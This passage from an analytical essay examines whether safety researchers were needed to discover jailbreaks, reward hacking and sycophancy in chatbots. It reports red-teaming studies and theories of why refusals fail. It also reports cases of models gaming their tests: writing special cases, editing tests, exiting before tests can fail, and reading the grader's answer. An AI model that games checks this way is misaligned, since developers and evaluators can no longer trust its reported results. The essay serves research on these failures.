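Microsoft had this problem long before anyone applied RLHF to a language model. On Wednesday 23 March 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating racist and political remarks, and then producing its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and took Tay offline. By Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for what Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, called a research project that "went awry".

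Lee wrote that Microsoft had built filters, stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one. So a company with a product to protect was already testing against hostile users in 2016. The attack on Tay wasn't a jailbreak in the strict sense, because Microsoft had relied on filters rather than training the model to refuse. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. In 2018 the company set up an AI red team to attack its own systems and find their weaknesses.

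Academics had been studying hostile inputs for longer. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington analysed spam filtering as a game against a spammer who adapts to the filter. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, who were trying to understand what neural networks learn, found that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a network misidentify it. Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford tested in 2017 whether reading-comprehension systems understood what they read, and found that distracting text cut the average score of 16 systems from 75 to 36 per cent. Two years later Eric Wallace and colleagues found inputs that reliably made GPT-2 produce racist text.

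Security researchers had also learned how easily defences fail. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and a seventh partially.

Work by Facebook's chatbot researchers is the best evidence that developers would have looked for this failure themselves. In 2019 Emily Dinan and colleagues paid people to write offensive messages that a detector would miss, retrained the detector on those messages, and repeated the process. In 2020 a Facebook team had people try to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies and used the conversations as training data. Both teams were red-teaming, though not under that name, because they were trying to build a chatbot that the public could use.

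### Two red teams and a million users

In February 2022 Ethan Perez, who later led Anthropic's first sycophancy tests, published a red-teaming study with Geoffrey Irving and other colleagues at DeepMind. They wanted to catch harmful behaviour before release, so they used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Their paper opens with Lee's admission about Tay, so these safety researchers took their leading example from a product failure.

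Anthropic followed in August with a study in which paid workers, rather than a model, wrote the attacks. Deep Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and published them for others to study. Larger models trained with RLHF were harder to attack than smaller ones, while plain language models showed no such trend. That was encouraging, but the study measured the average success of paid workers, and a developer has to worry about its most persistent users.

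OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and acknowledged in its announcement that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, so the company knew about the weakness in general terms. By 2 December Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about AI risk, had enough examples from Twitter to publish *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. ChatGPT passed a million users on 5 December, more people than any laboratory could have hired as a red team. By February 2023 Reddit users were on at least the fifth version of one popular jailbreak, which they kept rewriting as OpenAI blocked earlier versions. Most seem to have done it for fun or because the refusals irritated them.

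DeepMind's paper came out less than ten months before these jailbreaks, and Facebook's work came earlier still. Safety researchers therefore made the discovery itself happen only slightly sooner, if at all.

### Why refusals fail

In July 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two reasons why users can get round a model's refusals. One is that developers train a model to be helpful as well as to refuse, and an input can make these aims conflict. The other is that a model learns from an enormous range of text but is trained to refuse on a much narrower range, so it can be competent in situations where it never learned to refuse.

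Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to design new attacks. The attacks succeeded on every request in a collection from the red-teaming sets for GPT-4 and Claude, requests the developers had presumably tried hardest to guard against. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not be enough to solve the problem. Steinhardt had long been interested in AI safety and had co-written a well-known 2016 paper on it with Amodei, Christiano and others.

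In April 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues, mainly at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had made a more pessimistic argument, that training which only makes bad behaviour rarer can't make a model safe from every input. In a simplified version, the model is a mixture of two writers, a badly behaved one with a small weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one with the remaining $1-\alpha$. Text that the bad writer would be more likely to produce raises its weight. If each sentence of such text multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{\beta}$, the two writers become equally likely after about

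$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

sentences. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha$ at one in a thousand, that takes about 7 sentences. If further training cuts $\alpha$ to one in a million, it takes about 14. The developer has made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, but the attacker only has to write twice as much.

Real networks may not divide as neatly as the argument assumes. The argument also shows only that a successful input exists, not that anyone will find it, and it doesn't cover filters outside the model. Still, it gives a reason to expect that the failure will be hard to remove and that a patch won't fix it. Amnon Shashua, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded the language-model company AI21 Labs, so someone with a commercial stake in these models was willing to publish it.

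Published collections of attacks had mixed origins too. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues released a standard set of harmful requests, along with an automated attack that was developed on open models but also worked on commercial chatbots. The team included people from an AI safety organisation and specialists in machine learning and computer security. By then Alex Albert, a computer science student, was running a website of jailbreaks. Xinyue Shen and colleagues at CISPA, a German centre for information security, later collected 1,405 jailbreaks that users had posted over about a year. The attacks would have become public without safety researchers, but the standard sets of requests were probably less certain to appear, since a user who wants one answer has no need to compare models.

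### What a security budget would have bought

Software companies have faced hostile users for decades, and their record suggests what a chatbot company would have paid for. They do pay people to attack their products, but often only after customers have suffered. Microsoft made security a priority in January 2002, after a series of damaging worms, and from 2004 it required its product teams to follow a set procedure for finding flaws before release. It did not offer general rewards to outsiders who reported flaws until 2013, eighteen years after the browser company Netscape did.

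Chatbot companies would have had the same incentive. In December 2023 a customer got a Californian Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar. A month later the parcel firm DPD switched off part of its chatbot, which had sworn at a customer and criticised the company. Any business thinking of buying a chatbot would want to know that the supplier had tried to break it first. Red-teaming before release would almost certainly have become normal, though perhaps a year or two later than it did and with more attention to insults than to help with weapons.

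Much of what OpenAI now does about jailbreaks is security engineering. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests, which check whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds work again, and automated attackers that look for new ones. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, so the model couldn't do well just by recognising familiar attacks. In another test, the attackers could adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt.

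A programmer can usually repair ordinary software by finding and replacing the faulty lines, but a developer who retrains a model changes its behaviour in general and can lose protection it had before. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

A company would have had much less reason to pay for a public explanation of why its refusals fail, or to announce that the problem might be permanent. But in security, outsiders often do this work. Many are at universities, and since 2014 Google has paid its Project Zero team to find flaws in other companies' software and publish them, normally after giving the company 90 days to fix them. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the programmer Simon Willison named a related weakness "prompt injection", after a familiar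 attack on databases. In prompt injection, text from an outsider takes over an application built on a language model, and Willison warned that he knew of no reliable fix. Given how quickly security researchers took an interest, someone would probably have published an explanation like the one from Berkeley within a year or two.

### How long safeguards last

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having experts try to defeat them. Among other things, the experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards on requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second model's safeguards took more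 than 7 hours and required a new attack. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It expected a novice to need far longer than its experts, and noted that a model that complies may still give inaccurate answers.

These times depend heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attack. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Models do not become secure just by becoming more capable, so somebody has to decide to fund their defences.

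The emphasis on biology is hard to explain by concern for reputation alone. A company worried only about embarrassment would put its strongest defences around what ordinary customers are likely to see and share, and hardly any customers ask for help with a pathogen. Fear of lawsuits or regulation could be part of the reason. Another reason, according to the institute, is that a company can block requests more easily when few people have a legitimate use for the answer. But the emphasis would also make sense if people worried about catastrophes had influenced the spending, and this may be where safety-motivated researchers made the most difference to defences against jailbreaks.

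More recent tests show that companies still differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal attack cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. It called its attacks basic, so a more determined attacker might still succeed against those two.

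OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts in the company's own tests of hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, and it also runs separate classifiers to catch what the model lets through.

FAR.AI's results suggest that commercial pressure is not enough to make developers fix jailbreaks. The attacks were public, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a minimum standard built entirely from defences that other developers already use, so xAI and Google could have known about the weaknesses and copied the remedies. Google also employs many safety researchers, including some who helped start red-teaming in 2022, so in-house expertise was evidently not enough either. A dealer whose chatbot gives away a car will complain to its supplier, but the likely victims of a chemical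 attack are not customers, and a company can leave them poorly protected for a long time without losing any business.

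## What DeepSeek and other developers with little published safety research reported

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories with large safety teams. Companies that build comparable models but publish little safety research are the closest comparison group, though an imperfect one, because they could all read the earlier papers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, had published little safety research by early 2025. Its papers were about network design, coding, mathematics and theorem proving. The closest it came to safety research was a section of its January 2024 report on its first general model, which it had tested on 2,400 safety questions. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba's Qwen team have similar records, although Qwen also released models in 2025 that screen text for harmful content. xAI has published little research of any kind,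 but Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advises it. Meta is the weakest example of a developer with little safety research, since its chatbot researchers were already paying people to attack their systems in 2019. It is still a useful case because the needs of a public product seem to have driven that work more than fear of advanced AI.

### DeepSeek's trouble with reward models

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. In training, DeepSeek used rules to reward answers that rules could check, and a reward model for tasks such as creative writing. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each score as well as the score. DeepSeek wrote that this helped reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed.

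A reward model that returns only a number can base it on anything that tended to accompany good answers, such as length. Having the model write out its reasons first presumably ties the score more closely to the content. DeepSeek gave no figures, but Moonshot did for a similar idea a month later. In its spot checks of two models that marked answers to mathematics problems, the one that reasoned first was right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for the one that gave only a verdict.

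In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its working at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, whose training rewards came only from rules. A program compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. R1-Zero also earned a reward for separating its working from its answer. Its score on an American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training.

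The team left learned reward models out of this training because it had found that they "may suffer from reward hacking" in large runs. Retraining them would also have used more computing power and complicated the process. The January paper had no experiment to support the finding about reward hacking, but the revised version, which *Nature* published in September, included one in an appendix.

The experiment concerned R1's final stage of training, when DeepSeek wanted the model to handle requests with no single right answer. DeepSeek reused two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness model had learned from answers ranked by another AI model rather than by people. DeepSeek used its scores as the reward for training a language model, and the plot shows the reward trending upwards while the language model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming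 contest site, falls. DeepSeek concluded that a model can learn to write answers that a flawed reward model rates highly but people would not want.

This looks like the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the evidence is weaker because contest problems don't test helpfulness. The model could have become more helpful while getting worse at programming. In that case, the reward model was incomplete, but the model had not necessarily exploited its flaws. Asking people to compare answers from different points in the run would have helped settle this, but DeepSeek reported no such comparison.

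DeepSeek's capability-driven team had seen overoptimization damage something it cared about, so it had a good reason to stop training on preference rewards early. In the released R1, it found a workable limit by using these rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. Over that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares chatbot answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating also improved.

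### Where a rule can replace a judge

A rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward model because the reward depends on very little of the answer. If the solution to a problem is 12, the model is rewarded for writing 12 and gains nothing from sounding confident. A learned reward model can overrate answers unlike any in its training data.

But rules work only when the output can be checked. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine, and it acknowledged that nobody has a dependable reward for tasks such as writing. For such tasks it relied on supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Rules therefore help least with advice and conversation, which are the main reasons developers train on human preferences and where sycophancy does the most harm.

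Even when a question has a known answer, a model can guess it and earn the reward for bad reasoning. For this reason, Moonshot removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the training set for its Kimi k1.5 model. It also asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining problems without working them out, and dropped any problem the model got right within eight attempts. DeepSeek kept 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, and a random guess on a four-option question earns full reward a quarter of the time.

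### What *Nature*'s referees got DeepSeek to add

The first version of the R1 paper had no section on safety and gave no figure for how safe the model's safety training had made it. The paper mentioned a reward for harmlessness and reported that safety training had made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7 per cent on that test, and DeepSeek said it could have scored over 70 without the safety training.

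Eleven days after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried from a public test set.

The version in *Nature* has a long safety report, partly because of the referees. According to an editorial *Nature* published with the paper, the referees had noted a lack of information about safety testing, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek responded with a section comparing R1's safety with its rivals'. It also acknowledged that others could remove R1's protections through further training, though the safety report doesn't measure how easily.

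For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English and combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o rated unsafe.

| Model | Plain question | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 |
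| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That description is fair for plain questions but badly misleading for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek also doesn't explain why R1 did so much worse than V3, which started from the same base model.

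The filter works well in this test, but it is part of DeepSeek's online service. It searches the user's message for keywords and sends any conversation that contains one to V3 for review. Anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter, and DeepSeek advises companies that do so to build something similar. The filter also has a drawback, since the system refused 87.3 per cent of the jailbreak questions with the filter on.

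DeepSeek could evidently test for jailbreaks thoroughly and was willing to publish an embarrassing result. But it published that result only after *Nature*'s referees had asked about safety, eight months after the model's release. We can't tell whether it had run similar tests before January and not published the results.

### Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI

In 2023, Meta reported finding no overoptimization in Llama 2. It had worried that its reward models might drift from what people wanted, so it also scored the answers with a more general reward model trained on public data, and the scores did not diverge. Meta guessed that regularly collecting fresh comparisons and updating its models had helped. It also had more than 350 people attack the model, and over several rounds the number of successful attacks on the smallest version fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Meta reported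 no test of sycophancy.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where it came second. Users noticed that it was chatty and used a lot of emoji. The version Meta had released came 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Meta never reported this as a training failure, and the training had worked if Meta's aim was a high ranking.

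Alibaba's Qwen team has written about reward hacking mostly as an engineering problem. Its Qwen2.5 report from December 2024 warned that tuning a reward model to do well on one benchmark could make it worse on others, and that a better benchmark score did not reliably produce a better language model. The Qwen3 report of May 2025 recommended well-designed rules to prevent reward hacking. The 2024 Qwen2 report covered jailbreaks, comparing how often models gave harmful answers in four categories. Qwen2 did about as well as GPT-4, giving harmful answers to roughly 23 per cent of the pornography prompts and under 3 per cent of the prompts in each of the other categories. None of these reports measured sycophancy.

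Moonshot came closest to finding sycophancy in ordinary product work. To train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, it had the model judge its own answers against written criteria. Some criteria were meant to prevent reward hacking. One of these prohibited opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and another prohibited telling the user how good the answer was. Moonshot evidently expected a model trained to win a judge's approval to flatter, although it treated flattery as a way of tricking the judge. It didn't measure whether K2 abandoned correct answers or endorsed bad plans, and it admitted that its criteria might favour confident-sounding answers to uncertain questions.

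Moonshot also published jailbreak results. K2 passed 98 per cent of plain tests for harmful content, but only 65 per cent when the attacker led up to the request over several turns.

xAI is the only one of these companies that reported a sycophancy score for its main model. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and published one about six weeks later. It gave Grok 4 a sycophancy rate of 7 per cent. For Grok 4.1, in November, the rate was 19 per cent with reasoning turned on and 23 per cent without. xAI released it anyway, and announced that users had preferred it to the previous model in about 65 per cent of blind comparisons. The new model differed in many ways, so these figures don't show that people liked it for its sycophancy. They do show that a company can measure the fault, see it roughly triple,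 and still have a commercial reason to release the model. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o in April, but without a sycophancy score to warn it.

DeepSeek did not report sycophancy in its models, but outside researchers found it. In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave models subtly false theorems and asked for proofs. GPT-5 went along with the false theorem 29 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 70 per cent. DeepSeek could have tested for this itself, since the standard sycophancy tests had been public since 2023.

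The R1 team rewrote R1's training examples so that the model would reason in the first person, because users found this more engaging, and described the motive as primarily "product-driven". The team acknowledged that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should, but reported no test of whether it did.

### Borrowed terms and borrowed tests

These companies' reports draw on safety research and use its terms, which is evidence that they did not discover the failures for themselves. The R1 paper cites Gao and colleagues for the claim that a reward model which scores each step of a solution "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Gao's team had studied scores for whole answers and had not claimed that the effect was inevitable, so DeepSeek was citing the paper as a general authority. The 2016 safety paper by Amodei, Christiano and others had made "reward hacking" a standard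 term. DeepSeek's separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness follow a distinction that Anthropic popularised, and the revised paper cites Anthropic's work as well as Christiano's Atari paper. One of the six public safety benchmarks in the revised paper consists of attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected at Anthropic.

*DeepSeek-R1* cites no paper on sycophancy. xAI was the only company in this small group to report a sycophancy measurement, and it used a test from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. This is some evidence that published safety research affects what a product company measures, though xAI may have chosen the test because critics were demanding a safety report.

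These citations make the reports nearly useless as proof of independent discovery, but the reports are better evidence about motive. DeepSeek was selling programming ability, so it had a reason to care that its model was losing it, even without a theory of AI risk. Without Gao's paper, it would probably have wasted some training runs before it suspected the reward model. Sycophancy would not have drawn its attention in the same way, because it could have raised DeepSeek's scores with users.

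### Programs that cheat on their tests

Replacing the reward model with a compiler also created a new opportunity to cheat. A model rewarded when its program passes the tests might edit the tests, or write a program that returns the expected outputs for the test cases without doing the calculation.

Software engineers had encountered a version of this problem years earlier. In 2015, researchers at MIT re-examined several systems that repaired faulty programs automatically by trying changes until the tests passed. Most of the reported repairs were wrong, and the overwhelming majority amounted to deleting part of the program. The researchers wanted better repair tools and had no apparent interest in advanced AI. This is one of the clearest examples of independent discovery, although those systems searched for changes rather than learning from a reward.

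Evaluators seem to have been the first to report reward hacking in today's language models. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described a task in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to make a training script run faster. The model wrote code that just copied the final output. Developers reported similar behavior within months. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes wrote special cases to pass particular tests, or changed the tests, and attributed this to reward hacking during training. Many programmers who used the model then complained about this behavior.

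In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it claimed made some AI code run 10 to 100 times faster. Within about a day, social media users had found that some of the results were false, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked them.

In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model in training had found two tricks that worked in all its coding environments. One made the program exit before the tests could fail. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) helps explain why a trick that works everywhere is especially dangerous.

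The analysis starts from the formula for the ideal trained model, which also predicts when preference training increases sycophancy. A checker gives every accepted answer the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10 per cent of the time. After heavy training, it gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time and the wrong one 25 per cent. The test score has risen from 40 to 100 per cent, but a quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong.

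Real training differs from this because a model uses the same parameters for every question. When the checker accepts a wrong answer to one question, training makes that answer more likely on other questions too, and when the checker rejects it, training makes it less likely on them. The researchers tested this with a tiny network that learned single-digit multiplication from 64 questions. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8 per cent of its accepted answers were wrong. When each false answer worked on only one question, training cut the share to 2.5 per cent. When the same false answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16 per cent, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent and the result depended heavily on the size of each update. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker produced accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. This is a toy experiment, but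 it suggests that a developer should first repair the loopholes that work on many tasks.

A coding assistant that fakes its tests is obviously a bad product, and companies treat it as one. In May 2025 Anthropic advertised its Claude 4 models as 65 per cent less likely to take such shortcuts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Capability researchers have reported cases too. That September Jacob Kahn of Meta showed that coding agents, including one of Alibaba's, could search a project's later history for the real fix to a bug during SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. This failure fits the conjecture best of those considered here, because it corrupts a number that developers watch, makes their product worse, and can be found by reading the code.

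Cheating also makes other measurements less reliable. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case o3 searched the running program for the answer the grader had already calculated and returned it. On a larger and more varied set of tasks it cheated in under 1 per cent of attempts, so the rate depends heavily on the test.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 per cent of eight-hour tasks, cheats on 20 per cent and fails the rest. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 40 per cent if it counts as failure, and 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts. The horizon is therefore longer than eight hours, shorter, or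 exactly eight, depending on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR was still struggling to get a dependable figure in June 2026, when it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider robust.

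## How much was studied, published and called an alignment problem

DeepSeek saw that a reward model was hurting its programming scores, so it limited preference rewards to 400 training steps. That was sensible for a company trying to finish a product, but it left most questions about the failure unanswered. Safety researchers may have mattered less for noticing such failures than for influencing how far people studied them, whether they published the results and what they took the failures to mean.

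### Why a product team might stop early

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed that safety researchers should work on getting language models to use what they had already learned. She thought GPT-3 had probably learned enough medicine to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to write like those strangers. She saw closing the gap between what a model had learned and what it wrote as practice for supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Cotra accepted that any company selling a chatbot would also want to close this gap, but she gave three reasons why companies would go about it differently.

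A company can often improve its results by training a larger model, so it has less need to make better use of the one it has. It will also prefer easy problems, such as tasks where imitating people is good enough to sell or where a program can calculate the reward. And it will accept a fix that works for one product, as self-driving car firms did with hand-written rules. Cotra, by contrast, wanted methods that would still work on a model a hundred times larger.

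She suggested a kind of experiment called sandwiching, which shows the difference. Researchers choose a task on which one group of people knows less than the model and a second group, the experts, knows more. The first group has to supervise the model well enough to match what the experts would have achieved. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code. No company would train a product this way if it could hire programmers.

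Cotra's point about larger models has held up worst. The following year, InstructGPT showed that people could prefer a small model trained on human feedback to one a hundred times its size, and companies have spent heavily on such training ever since. Larger models would not have fixed most of the failures anyway. Anthropic and Google both found that sycophancy increased with model size, and the Berkeley researchers who explained jailbreaks didn't expect size alone to solve them. Overoptimization is a partial exception, because Gao's team found that developers could optimize harder against larger reward models before quality fell.

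She was more clearly right about easy problems. DeepSeek concentrated R1's reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, and left out proofs. Safety researchers worked on the harder problem of supervision. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people helped by an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the judgements of a much weaker model, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

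However, a company will evidently take on a hard supervision problem when the solution gives it an ability it wants. In November 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write proofs, which a second model marked. The second model could give a proof the right score while inventing faults in it, so DeepSeek trained it with another model that checked whether the faults were real. Safety researchers had worked for years on using AI systems to check other AI systems, and DeepSeek apparently reached the same problem because it wanted better mathematics.

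Examples of narrow fixes are easy to find. Microsoft limited Bing's conversations to five turns, and Moonshot prohibited its model from opening with praise. But OpenAI, which had many safety researchers, also began by rewriting ChatGPT's instructions when users complained about flattery in 2025. Any company starts with a narrow fix when its product behaves badly in public. Safety teams make a difference if someone keeps working on the problem after the complaints stop.

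Critics had told Christiano that RLHF covers up faults that developers would otherwise have to fix properly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he replied that without RLHF there would be "a thousand other hacks to try first". He was defending RLHF, but his reply also suggests that a product team left to itself could spend years patching symptoms without asking why they kept appearing.

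### The case for leaving RLHF to others

Some people in AI safety drew a different conclusion from the overlap with commercial work. They argued that if companies are going to train on human feedback anyway, safety researchers should leave the method to them and use their limited time on problems it won't solve. For instance, they could study whether a model learns to do whatever earns approval rather than what people want. One forum commenter made this case but admitted they hadn't thought about it enough to believe it.

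The person who replied thought this was a good general rule, with exceptions. They said work on RLHF might be valuable enough to justify the crowding, and safety researchers might attempt versions that companies wouldn't. Their example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit trying to get a model's error rate extremely low. Redwood wanted a story-writing program that would never continue a story with somebody getting hurt. It trained a filter, paid people to find injuries that the filter missed, and retrained it on what they found. People using a software tool took 13 minutes on average to find a miss before this retraining, and 26 minutes after it. There was little market for stories in which nobody gets hurt, but Redwood chose the task to practise preventing rare and serious failures.

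Anyone following the advice would still have studied overoptimization, sycophancy and jailbreaks, because RLHF doesn't solve them, but would have left others to build RLHF itself. That would have been difficult before 2020, when hardly any developer was building it for general language models. Christiano thought it was hard to interest people in the speculative faults of a method that nobody had put into practice. The advice became much better after InstructGPT gave companies a commercial reason to use RLHF. A safety researcher who spent 2024 making a reward model slightly more accurate was probably doing work that a product team would have done within months.

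### Counting the papers

How much safety researchers published on these failures is hard to establish. One of the more careful attempts is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They searched company websites and a preprint server for papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted if it could help develop AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 and put each under the one topic that fitted best.

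| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Explaining models' internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misalignment | 1 |

Human feedback was by far the largest category. Delaney and colleagues thought techniques such as RLHF benefited companies mainly by making chatbots much more helpful. They expected companies to focus on ready-to-use techniques and neglect speculative ones such as debate, which is close to what Cotra had predicted. They discussed flattery under honesty, where they counted three papers, and jailbreaks under robustness.

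The totals are rough. After Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy checked the field he knew and assumed that all the data was "fairly noisy". Another commenter on *IAPS* thought that outsiders might have written more than 90 papers on removing dangerous abilities alone, compared with two from the three companies. A third replied that counting papers was a poor way to compare them, which is a reasonable objection because Gao's scaling laws and a minor adjustment to a training method each count as one paper.

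In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025 and had authors at five companies or six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers gave each institution a proportional share of the credit. By this count, 16 per cent of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'.

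They also searched titles and abstracts for words such as "sycophancy", "persuasion", "addictive" and "reward-hacking", and found the equivalent of 6 company papers out of 1,527 and 16 university papers out of 3,578, or about 0.4 per cent of each. The search would have missed some important work, such as Gao's paper, whose abstract describes overoptimization without using any of those words. But even if the true figures were five times as high, sycophancy and reward hacking would have been minor subjects. If a few safety researchers had left the field, people could therefore have known much less about both.

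Company papers also reach more readers. In the same data, they averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. This matters for replaceability because, as Merton pointed out, a finding that nobody reads may have to be made again. The database lacked the InstructGPT paper's roughly 13,000 citations, a large omission given that it recorded only 17,709 for all of OpenAI's generative AI papers.

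*Whose Safety?* (2026) is a newer and much larger count, covering 69,290 papers accepted at ten academic venues between 2020 and 2025. It tracks safety and ethics research by year and venue, so it can't show what each company contributed. A growing number of safety papers proves little, because the total number of papers has grown too. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so the number of papers there on any topic would have almost tripled even if the topic's share had stayed the same.

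These counts support the view that sycophancy was a neglected subject. They can't show how many of the papers would not have been written without safety researchers, because they don't separate papers by motive or compare a company that has safety researchers with the same company without them.

### Data that outsiders could use

If a company publishes a paper on its raters' biases without releasing the raters' choices, outsiders cannot check the claims. OpenAI's summarisation team released about 65,000 comparisons of summaries in 2020. In April 2022, Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful of two chatbot replies.

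Meta used both collections in 2023 to train the reward models for Llama 2, along with more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own that it didn't release. That year a Stanford team used Anthropic's data to test direct preference optimization, the best-known method of training on comparisons without a separate reward model. Sharma's team used the same data to find out which features of an answer raters rewarded. If Anthropic hadn't released it, outsiders could not have checked whether agreement with the user was one of those features.

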